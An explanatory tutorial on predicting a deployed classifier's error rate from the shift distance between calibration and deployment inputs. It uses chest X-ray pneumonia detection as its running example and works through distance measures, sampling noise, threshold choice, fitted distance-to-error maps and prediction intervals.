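# Predicting a Classifier's Error Rate from the Distance Between Calibration and Deployment Inputs

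## Estimating a deployed classifier's error rate without labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Its developers measure its error rate by running it on inputs whose correct classes, or labels, they know. Once the classifier is in use, its inputs come from other places and later times, usually without labels, and its error rate may differ greatly from the one measured in development. Several methods try to estimate the current error rate from the unlabelled inputs, the classifier itself and the old labelled data. One of them measures the distance between the new inputs and the old ones and converts it into a predicted error rate.

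Pneumonia detection shows why such an estimate would be useful. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from others. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network trained at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had an AUC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients but 0.717 on patients of the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH). Such drops are common. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, 81% of which were less accurate on outside data.

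Zech and colleagues could measure the drop because they had labels for both places. Mount Sinai's images came without any, so the team labelled 405 radiology reports by hand and trained a text classifier to infer the rest. A hospital that has just installed the software has to wait for labels. The classifier receives each X-ray immediately, but the radiologist's report comes later, and a usable label comes later still, if anyone extracts one. Outside medicine the wait can be longer. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of loans, where a default may become known only months after the lending decision.

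### Error rate and conditional error

A classifier's error rate is the share of its predictions that are wrong on a given population of inputs. Much of the literature reports accuracy instead, which is one minus the error rate. The error rate depends on both the classifier and the population, so the same classifier has one error rate at Mount Sinai and another at the NIH.

The error rate can also be misleading when one class is rare. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A program that always answers "no pneumonia" would have those same error rates, so it would look accurate on the NIH images despite detecting no cases. This is one reason medical studies often prefer the AUC or similar measures. Still, the error rate is the simplest measure to estimate, and most methods start with it.

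The method compares a deployment batch, as a group, with a calibration sample. The calibration sample is a set of labelled inputs that the developers held out of training so that training would not bias the error rate measured on them. For the Mount Sinai network, it could be the X-rays of the patients whom the team reserved for testing. A deployment batch is a group of unlabelled inputs that arrive in use, such as one week's X-rays at the new hospital.

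Some inputs are harder than others, and conditional error expresses this. Written η(x), it is the probability that the classifier is wrong on one particular input x. It need not be 0 or 1. Two patients can have X-rays that look alike while only one of them has pneumonia, and then whatever answer the classifier gives to such an image will sometimes be wrong. The error rate on a population P is the average of conditional error over the inputs in P:

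err(P) = Σₓ P(x) · η(x)

Here P(x) is the frequency of input x, and an integral replaces the sum when inputs vary continuously. The identity is the rule for averaging over cases. It separates the frequencies P(x) from the conditional errors η(x), both of which can change between calibration and deployment.

Suppose a classifier errs on 20% of X-rays from portable machines and 10% of X-rays from fixed ones. At a hospital where four in five X-rays are portable, its error rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. At a hospital where one in five is portable, and nothing else differs, its error rate is 12%, so a large change in the inputs can lower the error rate.

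The average of η(x) over a batch is the expected share of errors, and the actual share varies around it by chance. If the average is 10% and the batch has 500 inputs whose errors are independent, the standard deviation of the actual share is at most about 1.3 percentage points. Even a perfect method would miss the actual share by about that much.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

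Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(x) in the identity above, but not the relation between each input and its label, η(x). The hospitals differed at least partly in this way. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average and the NIH's were 47, and older patients' chests look different. If a given image is equally likely to indicate pneumonia at both hospitals, the age difference changes only the mix of images.

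Label shift is a change in how common each class is, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses diagnosis as a motivating example. Diseases cause symptoms, so an outbreak changes how many people are ill without changing what the illness looks like. The difference in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai (34.2%) and NIH (1.2%) is a very large label shift, and it changes η(x). For example, if a kind of image is ten times as common among patients with pneumonia as among patients without it, then by Bayes' rule a patient with this image has pneumonia with probability 84% at Mount Sinai and 11% at NIH. If the classifier answers "pneumonia", its conditional error on the image is 16% at Mount Sinai and 89% at NIH.

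(Definitions in print do not always agree. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, write label shift with the probability of the label given the image held fixed, which is the condition for covariate shift. Their experiments, which resample the test images to a chosen frequency of disease, fit Lipton and colleagues' definition.)

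Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, and it can occur while the inputs look the same. The most likely source in the pneumonia study is the labelling. A proprietary program with handcrafted rules produced the NIH labels from radiology reports, while the team's own statistical text classifier produced the Mount Sinai labels. If the two programs treat a phrase such as "possible early pneumonia" differently, identical X-rays get different labels, and the same prediction can count as correct under one set of labels and wrong under the other. Comparing the images could not reveal this difference. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this kind of change annotation shift and see no clear remedy without explicit assumptions about how the labelling changed.

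In practice, moves between hospitals mix all three, and it can be hard to decide which description fits. Castro and colleagues argue that it depends on what causes what. If the label records the disease itself, the disease affects how the image looks, and a change in prevalence is naturally a label shift. A label that records a reader's judgment is instead based on the image, so a change in patients looks more like covariate shift. Labels from radiology reports, as at Mount Sinai and the NIH, don't fit neatly into either case, because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests.

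Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can recover the error rate of an arbitrary classifier from old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs, however plentiful, without an assumption about the kind of distribution shift. Any predicted error rate therefore depends on such an assumption, even if it is unstated.

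### Two meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration" has two meanings in this field. It can mean using labelled data to set or fit something, as in "calibration sample". It can also mean the match between a classifier's accuracy and its confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its predicted class. If confidence is calibrated, 90% of predictions with confidence 0.9 are correct, and likewise at every other level.

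A single procedure often involves both meanings of calibration. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers adjust a model's confidence until it matches the accuracy observed on held-out labelled data. In the chest X-ray study *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) set aside 4,000 images as a calibration set and used them to calibrate the model's confidence.

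A calibration sample from one site does not guarantee that a classifier's confidence will be calibrated at another. Zech and colleagues plotted the observed frequency of pneumonia against its predicted probability, where perfect agreement would give a slope of 1. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH images and 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai images. Some failure of this kind was to be expected because the prevalence of pneumonia differed so much between the two sites.

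### Have the inputs changed, how many predictions are wrong, and which ones?

Someone running a classifier at a new hospital might want to know whether the X-rays differ from the old ones, how many of this week's predictions are wrong, or whether the prediction for a particular patient is wrong. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others, though they are easy to confuse.

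Changes in the inputs are often easy to detect. Zech and colleagues trained a network to name the hospital system from the X-ray alone, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, so the inputs had certainly changed. But AUC can fall a lot, a little or not at all even when the hospital can be recognized almost perfectly. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) treats detecting a shift and judging whether it does harm as separate goals, on the grounds that data shift constantly in practice and often harmlessly.

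Badea and colleagues separated a change in a classifier's internal representations from a change in its errors. In two public chest X-ray classifiers, they altered the representations of the images only in directions that the last layer ignores. Every output stayed the same to thirteen decimal places, so the number of errors could not change. A monitor that compared the representations still raised an alarm in all six trials. It correctly detected that the representations had moved, but it would have been a mistake to read the alarm as a sign of more errors.

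The size of a shift is no better a guide to the error rate than the fact that a shift was detected. Leest and colleagues point out that a database fault that wipes out a whole group of columns may barely affect a model, while a short delay in updating one important column may badly degrade its performance. It matters whether the new inputs fall where the conditional error η(x) is high, and a measure of how many inputs moved, or how far, does not show this.

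Knowing how many predictions are wrong is different from knowing which ones are wrong. If a classifier mislabels 10% of a batch of X-rays, a program that reports a 10% chance of error for every X-ray gets the batch's error rate exactly right but doesn't help a doctor choose which ones to recheck. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports a milder example from a comparison of two ways to score how likely an image classifier was to be wrong on each image. The two sets of scores were about equally good as probabilities, but one was clearly worse at ranking errors above correct predictions. This ranking matters for a classifier that abstains on doubtful inputs, and a detector of unusual inputs also has to judge each input individually.

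A shift distance is a single number that measures how much the distribution of deployment inputs differs from that of the calibration sample. Estimating the error rate from this distance requires first using labelled examples to learn how the error rate varies with it. Because the distance describes the whole batch, it cannot identify which individual predictions are wrong.

### From distance to predicted error

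*Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (Deng and Zheng, 2020) describes an early version of the method for image classifiers. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021), whose motivating example is an X-ray classifier at a new hospital, outlines much the same method. The program first converts each input to a list of numbers in a feature space, often the activity of a late layer of the classifier. It then compares the features of the deployment batch with those of the reference data and reduces the difference to a single shift distance. The choice of reference data varies; Deng and Zheng use the training images. To turn the distance into an error rate, the developers need labelled shifted batches that differ in their shifts. They can make these by blurring, darkening or rotating labelled images, since a blurred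 stop sign is still a stop sign. They compute the distance and error rate of each batch and fit a function from one to the other, the distance-to-error map. When an unlabelled batch arrives, they compute its distance and read the predicted error rate off the map.

Guillory and colleagues call the labelled shifted batches "calibration" sets, and *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023), which applies the idea to traffic signs, does the same. These batches differ from the calibration sample, which supplies the starting point for measuring distance and the error rate at that point. The shifted batches supply error rates at greater distances. A developer with only the calibration sample can measure how far a new hospital's X-rays are from the old ones, but has no labelled evidence of the error rate at that distance.

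## Measuring how far deployment inputs have moved

A shift distance depends on which features a program compares, whether it first reduces the number of features, which formula it applies, and how large the batch is. A distance of 0.2 therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was computed.

### Pixels, late layers and class scores

The most direct features of an X-ray are its pixels, but a single pixel has little meaning. If a patient stands slightly to the left, thousands of pixels change but the diagnosis stays the same. A late layer of the classifier gives a shorter list of numbers, which training has shaped to help separate the classes. Guillory and colleagues mostly use the penultimate layer, just before the one that produces the class scores. Another option is to use the class scores themselves, which give one probability for each class.

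Farhad and colleagues measured how far traffic signs were from the training images, using both pixels and the 100 features in the last layer of their network. Correctly and incorrectly classified signs differed only slightly in pixel distance, but more clearly in last-layer distance. They then reduced the 100 features to 11 numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most and describes each input by its position along them. The 11 directions accounted for at least 85% of the variance. This reduction makes the computation faster, but the distance no longer reflects shifts along the discarded directions.

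Rabanser and colleagues made a broader comparison on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They applied many artificial shifts and counted how often a statistical test detected them. When they tested one feature at a time on batches of 500 images, the test detected 47% of shifts from the pixels and 65% from the class scores. When they tested all features together, it detected at most 47% from the class scores. It did best, at 53%, with features from an untrained autoencoder, a network with random weights that reduced each image to 32 numbers. The best features therefore depend on the formula applied to them. Features that make shifts easy to detect may not be the best for predicting errors.

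Any reduction gives some different inputs the same features. Rabanser and colleagues note that it is easy to construct a shift that changes the inputs but not the features, though they suspect that such shifts are rare when nobody is trying to cause them. Class scores can also miss a more ordinary shift. If a new scanner led the classifier to give wrong answers with the same spread of confidence it used to have for right ones, the class scores would have the same distribution as before, and any distance between the old and new distributions would be zero.

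### One feature at a time

The simplest formulas compare the values of a single feature. They use the cumulative distribution function F(x), which is the share of values at or below x. Let F describe the calibration sample and G the deployment batch. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two functions:

KS = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|

It lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0.3 means that, for some cut-off, the shares of inputs below it differ by 30 percentage points. The one-dimensional Wasserstein distance is the total area between the functions:

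W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

The 1-Wasserstein distance between a feature's calibration and deployment distributions is the smallest average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other, in the feature's units.

Suppose a feature has the values 0, 1 and 2 in the calibration sample and 1, 2 and 4 in the deployment batch. The cumulative shares are 1/3 and 0 at x = 0, 2/3 and 1/3 at x = 1, and 1 and 2/3 at x = 2. The gap is 1/3 from 0 up to 4, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 1/3 and the Wasserstein distance is 4 × 1/3 = 4/3. Pairing the sorted values gives the same Wasserstein distance, because the moves of 1, 1 and 2 average 4/3. If the 4 becomes 40, the gap is still 1/3 but extends to 40, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance stays the same and the Wasserstein distance rises to about 13.3.

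Neither behaviour is always better. If the 40 comes from a faulty sensor, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is useful because one reading cannot dominate it. But if a tenth of the patients really have moved ten times further from the old ones, that distance may not change. The Wasserstein distance does change, but it is the same for a shift of 1 in every value as for a shift of 10 in a tenth of them. It also depends on units, so developers need to put features on a common scale before combining them.

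Three other measures appear in this literature. The Cramér-von Mises distance adds up the squared gaps between F and G, so it reflects the whole range and not just the largest gap. Anderson-Darling does the same but gives more weight to the tails. The Epps-Singleton test compares characteristic functions, which are averages of waves of the form e^(itx). Farhad and colleagues evaluate them at t = 0.4 and t = 0.8. A test that uses only two points can miss some differences between distributions, but its statistic follows a known distribution when there is no shift, so it is quick to check whether chance could explain the result.

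### Averaging over features

An X-ray has many features, but the formulas above apply to only one. Farhad and colleagues compute a distance for each feature and take the average, which they acknowledge is a limitation. The average ignores correlations between features. Suppose half the calibration inputs have the features (0, 0) and half have (1, 1), while the deployment inputs are split evenly between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each feature is 0 in half of each group and 1 in the other half, so every one-dimensional distance is zero, even though the groups have no inputs in common. Averaging also dilutes a change that affects few features. If one feature in 100 shifts by a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.5 and the rest don't change, the average rises by only 0.005.

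Rabanser and colleagues avoided the dilution by testing each feature separately and using the one with the strongest evidence of a change. To limit false alarms, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of features. To their surprise, this method detected shifts about as often as tests that compared all features together. Real shifts often change individual features as well as the correlations between them.

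Another refinement is to compare each class separately. In *SafeML*, Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) introduced a monitoring method that stores statistics for each class during training and compares them with those of later inputs. The later inputs have no labels, so the method groups them by the classifier's predictions. Comparing within groups makes the distance less sensitive to changes in how common each class is. A misclassified input ends up in the wrong group, where it may look unusual and raise the distance. However, each group is smaller than the whole batch, so chance affects each comparison more.

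### Comparing all features together

**Fréchet distance.** Let μ and A be the mean and covariance matrix of the calibration features, and ν and B those of the deployment features. A covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The Fréchet distance is

FD = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A + B − 2(A^½ B A^½)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The first term measures how far the average input has moved, and the second how much the spread and the correlations have changed. With one feature the formula reduces to (μ − ν)² + (σ − τ)², where σ and τ are the two standard deviations. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the idea to a 1957 paper by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Its best-known use today is to judge image generators by comparing their images with real ones.

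The formula gives the exact squared Wasserstein-2 distance (the version based on squared moves) if both groups of features follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution. For other distributions, it still uses only means and covariances. *FLD+* (2024) gives an example in which a single round Gaussian cloud and a mixture of four clouds have the same overall mean and covariance, so their Fréchet distance is 0. In a hospital, the distance could also fail to detect a population splitting into two distinct groups if the overall mean and covariance stayed the same.

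Small differences in the formula also matter. Guillory and colleagues print it without the square on the first term, which changes how much a shift in the mean counts relative to a change in spread. Developers therefore cannot apply a distance-to-error map fitted with one version to distances computed with the other.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).** Take any function of the features, average it over each group, and note the difference. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define MMD as the largest difference that any function in a chosen family can produce. For a suitable family, this search has a closed form based on a kernel k(x, y), which is a score for how similar two inputs are:

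MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are calibration inputs, y and y′ are deployment inputs, and E is an average over pairs. MMD is large when inputs resemble others in their own group more than inputs in the other group. The kernel is often Gaussian, exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between inputs grows.

The kernel determines which differences between distributions MMD can detect. Gretton and colleagues show that with a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, it can be zero for distributions that share a mean and variance but have differently shaped tails. A linear kernel compares only the means, and *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) lists it as an example of a kernel that cannot distinguish all distributions. Guillory and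 colleagues use "MMD" to mean the distance between the average features of the two groups, which is the linear version, so their results provide little evidence about the Gaussian version.

*Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) describes a common rule that sets the width σ to the median distance between all pairs of inputs. If the pairs include deployment inputs, the width changes with every batch. This is harmless for a single test but makes distances hard to compare over time, so a developer who plans to fit a map should fix the width in advance.

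**Domain-classifier distance.** A program can also train a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If ε is its error rate on inputs that it did not see in training, the distance is

D = 2(1 − 2ε)

Guessing gives ε = 0.5 and a distance of 0, while perfect separation gives ε = 0 and a distance of 2. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues derive the formula from a difference in frequencies in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. Suppose the second classifier answers "calibration" for inputs in some region R of the feature space. It is wrong about calibration inputs outside R and deployment inputs inside R. With equal numbers from both groups, ε = ½(1 − P(R)) + ½Q(R), where P(R) and Q(R) are the shares of calibration and deployment inputs in R. Rearranging gives 1 − 2ε = P(R) − Q(R), so the distance, 2(1 − 2ε), is twice the difference between the two shares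 for the best region the second classifier can find.

The formula works only with equal numbers of calibration and deployment inputs, unless we average the error rates of the two groups with equal weight. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 50 deployment inputs, a classifier that labels every input "calibration" is wrong only 4.8% of the time, so the formula gives a distance of 1.81 even though the classifier has learned nothing.

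*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) gives a practical way to estimate the distance. It pools the two groups, splits the pool at random into halves, trains a range of linear classifiers on one half to tell the groups apart, measures their errors on the other, and calculates the distance from the lowest error. The result depends on the kind of classifier, because a linear one cannot find a curved boundary. The distance also stops growing once the groups can be fully separated. Zech and colleagues used a network to recognize which hospital system an image came from. If it did as well on all images as on the NIH ones, the distance would be 1.998 out of a maximum of 2, and images from an even more unusual hospital could hardly increase it.

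Ben-David and colleagues also show how much the choice of features matters. They compared financial news with biomedical abstracts, for a program that labels each word's part of speech. For the same texts, the distance between the two collections was 1.796 with about three million raw features, 0.223 after a random projection to 200 features, and 0.211 after a projection designed to find words that play similar roles in both collections. Although the last two distances were almost equal, the program trained on the random projection had an error rate of 56.1% on the biomedical text, compared with 21.6% for the program trained on the designed projection. The random projection had made the collections look alike partly by discarding information that the program needed.

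The table applies all five distances to the earlier example, in which the calibration values are 0, 1 and 2.

| Distance | Deployment values 1, 2, 4 | Deployment values 1, 2, 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Wasserstein | 1.33 | 13.3 |
| Fréchet (dividing by 3 for variances) | 1.96 | 478 |
| MMD² with kernel exp(−(x − y)²) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Domain classifier with a single cut-off | 0.67 | 0.67 |

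The Fréchet distance grows fastest because it squares the movement. MMD stays the same because, with this kernel, a value of 4 is already so unlike the calibration values that moving it to 40 makes almost no difference. A domain classifier that can only choose a cut-off gives exactly twice the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, since both use the cut-off where the shares of calibration and deployment inputs below it differ most.

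### Sampling noise and batch size

Two groups of patients from the same hospital differ by chance, so most measured distances are above zero even when nothing has changed. For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the size of this effect is well known. With n calibration inputs and m deployment inputs, all independent, chance alone pushes the distance above

1.358 × √((n + m) / (nm))

about 5% of the time. This is the 5% critical value. With 1,000 calibration inputs, it is 0.197 for a batch of 50 and 0.074 for a batch of 500. Even an unlimited batch would leave it at 0.043, because the calibration sample has noise of its own.

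The average distance also depends on batch size. When nothing has changed, it is about 0.13 for a batch of 50 and 0.05 for a batch of 500. If a developer fits a distance-to-error map on batches of 500 and then applies it to batches of 50, the typical distance more than doubles even though the patients are the same, and the map predicts additional errors that do not occur. The developer should fit and use the map at the same batch size, with the same calibration sample. Averaging over many features makes the distance less variable but does not correct this bias, because the average of eleven distances that are each 0.13 too high is also 0.13 too high.

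The Fréchet distance is especially sensitive to small samples because it requires estimating a whole covariance matrix, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries for a network layer with 2,048 features. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, proved that, for Gaussian features, the usual estimate can be too high by an amount proportional to d²/n, where d is the number of features and n here is the number of sampled inputs. Suppose every feature is independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, so the true distance is 0, and the calibration distribution is known exactly. A batch of 500 then gives an average distance of about 0.09 with 11 features and more than 5 with 100 features, whereas a real movement of two standard deviations in one feature would add only 4. Using a few principal components therefore reduces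 this error as well as saving time.

This bias can reverse a comparison. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) constructs cases in which the closer distribution usually gets the larger estimated distance, and proves that no estimator of the Fréchet distance is unbiased for all distributions. Chen and colleagues describe a method that reduces the bias but makes the estimate more variable. It splits N inputs into groups of N/3 and 2N/3, computes a distance for each, and subtracts the first distance from twice the second. If the bias with n inputs is a/n for some constant a, both terms contribute a bias of 3a/N, and the subtraction cancels it.

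Estimates of MMD² can avoid the bias more easily, by leaving out each input's similarity to itself. Gretton and colleagues point out that the resulting estimate can be slightly negative. Its average no longer depends on batch size, but its variability still does. Kernel methods also work less well when inputs have many features. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) examines this problem, and Rabanser and colleagues give it as a reason to reduce the number of features first.

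In their experiments, the number of images needed to detect a shift depended heavily on the shift's strength. Using class scores, they detected large shifts 54% of the time with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect small shifts as often. But large samples also reveal differences that hardly matter. The standard training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are supposed to come from the same distribution, but the tests found a real shift between them, which did not harm the classifier. Many of the most unusual images were sixes, which leaned slightly to the right in the training set.

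### Choosing a batch size and a threshold

Early work on SafeML required users to collect "enough" inputs and to set a distance above which they would stop trusting the classifier, but did not explain how to choose either number. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) proposed a procedure for choosing both and tested it on traffic signs and in CARLA, a driving simulator.

In CARLA, they simulated safe, moderate and dangerous drivers, who differed in speed, obedience to traffic signs and distance from other cars. The classifier had to recognize the type of driver. They chose the batch size using power analysis, which calculates how many inputs a test needs to detect a difference of a given size with a given probability. The largest number needed for any type of driver was 91. They multiplied it by a safety factor of 1.3 and chose 120, which matched four seconds of simulation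 at 30 frames per second. Consecutive frames are very similar, however, so 120 of them contain less information than the 120 independent inputs a standard power analysis assumes.

Farhad and colleagues set the threshold using the classifier's known mistakes. Over the whole test set, one of their classifiers had an average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from the training data of 0.019 for correctly classified points and 0.083 for misclassified ones. There were many more correct points, which could have explained part of the gap, so they repeated the comparison with equal numbers. The misclassified points were still further away, and their distance became the starting threshold. For the simulator's first town, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance had a mean of 0.087 and a standard deviation of 0.02. They raised the threshold in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation. At each step, they counted how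 many batches with no correct predictions were above it, and how many with 80% correct predictions were, treating the latter as false alarms.

With moderate drivers, every distance except Kolmogorov-Smirnov had a suitable threshold. Sampling noise may explain the exception. For 120 independent inputs, chance alone gives an average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of about 0.08, even against unlimited training data, which is only slightly below the threshold of 0.087. With dangerous drivers, the balance between detections and false alarms was much worse. Two other simulated towns gave similar results. The test was also easy, since a monitor that can separate batches with 0% accuracy from batches with 80% may be unable to separate 80% from 90%.

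In the traffic-sign experiment, the network was right 99.73% of the time, which left too few errors to study. Farhad and colleagues therefore excluded one class of sign so that it would count as outside the network's scope, and accuracy fell to 97.5%. With features from the last layer, a suitable threshold completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. Most of the incorrect ones were signs of the excluded class, so the result is better evidence about unfamiliar signs than about familiar signs that the network misclassifies.

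In the 2023 paper, Farhad and colleagues replaced the power analysis with a bootstrap method that does not assume a particular distribution. They repeatedly drew random groups of correctly and incorrectly classified inputs, computed their distances from the training data, and compared these with the critical value for that group size. A trial succeeded if the correct group was below the critical value and the incorrect group above it. They increased the group size until every trial succeeded. On the driving data this gave 140 inputs, compared with 120 from the earlier t-test analysis. They took the similarity as support for the new method, although the 120 included the safety factor and the t-test gave only 91 without it.

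For traffic signs, the number of images needed was the same under the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Anderson-Darling and Epps-Singleton measures, and Farhad and colleagues used batches of 50. Fifty images are enough to tell a group of correct classifications from a group of incorrect ones, but estimating an error rate is much harder. If a classifier's expected error rate is 10%, the share of errors in a batch of 50 has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, so even with labels, a single batch could not reliably distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 15%.

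## Turning a distance into a predicted error rate

A shift distance of 0.15 could correspond to an error rate of 2% or 50%, depending on the classifier, the features and the distance formula. Developers therefore can't read it as a 15% error rate, and have to learn how distance relates to error rate from labelled batches of shifted inputs.

### The fitting procedure

1. Fix the calibration sample, the feature space, the distance formula and the batch size.
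2. Take labelled inputs that the classifier did not see in training, and make them into many batches with shifts of different kinds and strengths. For X-rays, this could mean lowering the contrast, adding noise or changing the share of images from portable machines.
3. For each batch j, compute its distance dⱼ from the calibration sample. Compare the classifier's predictions with the labels to get its error rate eⱼ.
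4. Choose a family of functions, such as straight lines, and find the member g that makes the sum of (eⱼ − g(dⱼ))² as small as possible. This g is the distance-to-error map.
5. Test the map on labelled batches with kinds of shift that played no part in the fit.
6. When an unlabelled batch arrives, compute its distance d. If d lies within the range of the fitted distances, report g(d) as the predicted error rate.

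The distance and error rate in each pair both contain sampling noise. Noise in the error rates largely averages out over many batches, but noise in the distances makes the fitted curve flatter than the true relation, because some batches have a large distance by chance and no extra errors. The flatter curve is still the right one for prediction as long as the deployment batches are equally noisy, which is another reason to keep the batch size fixed.

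A developer can make a thousand batches from one collection of images, but the batches are not independent evidence. If the original images happen to be easy to classify, the error rates of all the batches will be too low.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer makes four labelled shifted batches of X-rays. Their distances are 0.02, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and their error rates are 5%, 9%, 16% and 24%. The average distance is 0.155 and the average error rate is 13.5%. The slope of the least-squares line is

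Σ(dⱼ − 0.155)(eⱼ − 0.135) / Σ(dⱼ − 0.155)² = 0.0303 / 0.0443 = 0.684

and its intercept is 0.135 − 0.684 × 0.155 = 0.029. The map is therefore

error ≈ 0.029 + 0.684 × distance

The fitted line predicts an error rate of about 13.2% for an unlabelled batch at a distance of 0.15. At the four distances used to fit it, the line gives 4.3%, 9.7%, 16.6% and 23.4%, each less than one percentage point from the measured error rate.

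That close fit does not justify using the line at a distance of 0.50, where it predicts an error rate of 37.1%. None of the four batches had a distance above 0.30, and beyond that the error rate could level off or rise much faster. The intercept of 2.9% is also an extrapolation, because the smallest distance in the data is 0.02, where the error rate was 5%.

### Lines, curves and steps

The line is slightly too low at both ends and slightly too high in the middle, which suggests that the true relation curves upwards. A degree-2 polynomial fits better:

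error ≈ 0.040 + 0.438 × distance + 0.764 × distance²

The fitted parabola misses the four error rates by at most 0.2 points, but it has three adjustable numbers and only four batches to fit, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. Polynomials can also predict impossible error rates, and this one predicts 124% at a distance of 1. If the error rates in the data flatten out, a fitted parabola may peak and then predict fewer errors as the shift grows.

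A logarithmic curve, a × log(distance + b) + c, rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so it suits a classifier whose error rate increases most with the first small shift. In the example, the errors rise faster and faster, so an increasing logarithmic curve can at best approximate the straight line. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, flattens at both ends, which suits an error rate because error rates cannot go below 0 or above 1.

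A monotone fit assumes only that the error rate never falls as the distance grows. The usual method, isotonic regression, keeps the error rates that already rise and averages neighbours that are out of order. If the third batch had an error rate of 8% instead of 16%, the method would replace both the 9% and the 8% with 8.5%. The actual four values already rise, so the fit passes through all of them. If the developer joins them with straight segments, the prediction at 0.15 is 12.5%, halfway between 9% and 16%.

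| Fit | Predicted error at 0.15 | Predicted error at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 13.2% | 37.1% |
| Degree-2 polynomial | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| Monotone, level after the last point | 12.5% | 24.0% |

The choice of function hardly affects the predicted error rate within the range of the data, but almost entirely determines it outside that range. With few batches, a line is usually the safest choice because it has only two parameters to fit. Deng and Zheng found that their linear map worked reasonably well with 50 batches, while a neural network needed many more.

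### Prediction intervals

A predicted error rate is more useful with a range around it. For the straight line in the example, the textbook formula gives a 95% prediction interval of 13.2% ± 4.5 points at a distance of 0.15. The interval is much wider than the residuals suggest, because a line with two adjustable numbers will pass close to any four points that roughly line up. At 0.50 the interval is 37.1% ± 8.0 points, but it holds only if the line continues that far, and the developer has no evidence that it does.

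Even within the fitted range, the formula assumes that new batches scatter around the line as the old ones did, but a new kind of shift may lie far from it. To allow for this, a developer can fit the line on some kinds of shift, test it on one batch from each of 19 other kinds, and use the largest gap between predicted and measured error rates as the half-width of the interval. If the deployment shift were drawn at random from the same pool of kinds, the interval would contain the true error rate with a probability of at least 95%. The probability could be lower if the shift comes from outside that pool, such as a move to a new hospital when the pool contains only image corruptions.

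In *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2020) tested how much simulated shifts help in setting the interval's width. They used 15 tabular datasets, such as bank and phishing records. To create a shift, they split a dataset in two at some value of one feature and drew the old and new inputs from the two parts in different proportions. Their predictors average a correctness score over the inputs instead of mapping distance to error, but their method for building intervals works with any predictor.

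They gave each interval a penalty, which was higher if the interval was too narrow to contain the true accuracy or wider than necessary. For one of their predictors, intervals based on the ordinary standard error had an average penalty of 2.41. Rescaling them using simulated shifts from other datasets reduced this to 1.77, and a single constant width chosen the same way did nearly as well, at 1.83. The ordinary intervals did poorly because the standard error shrinks as the batch grows, even though a larger batch doesn't reduce the shift's effect on accuracy.

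Elder and colleagues got the best intervals, with a cost of 1.33, by training another model to predict the size of the predictor's errors. This model still did best, though by a smaller margin, when they created shifts by removing groups of similar inputs instead. Its most useful features came from classifiers trained to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs, as in the domain-classifier distance. A shift distance can therefore help in judging how far to trust a predicted error rate, even one produced by another method.

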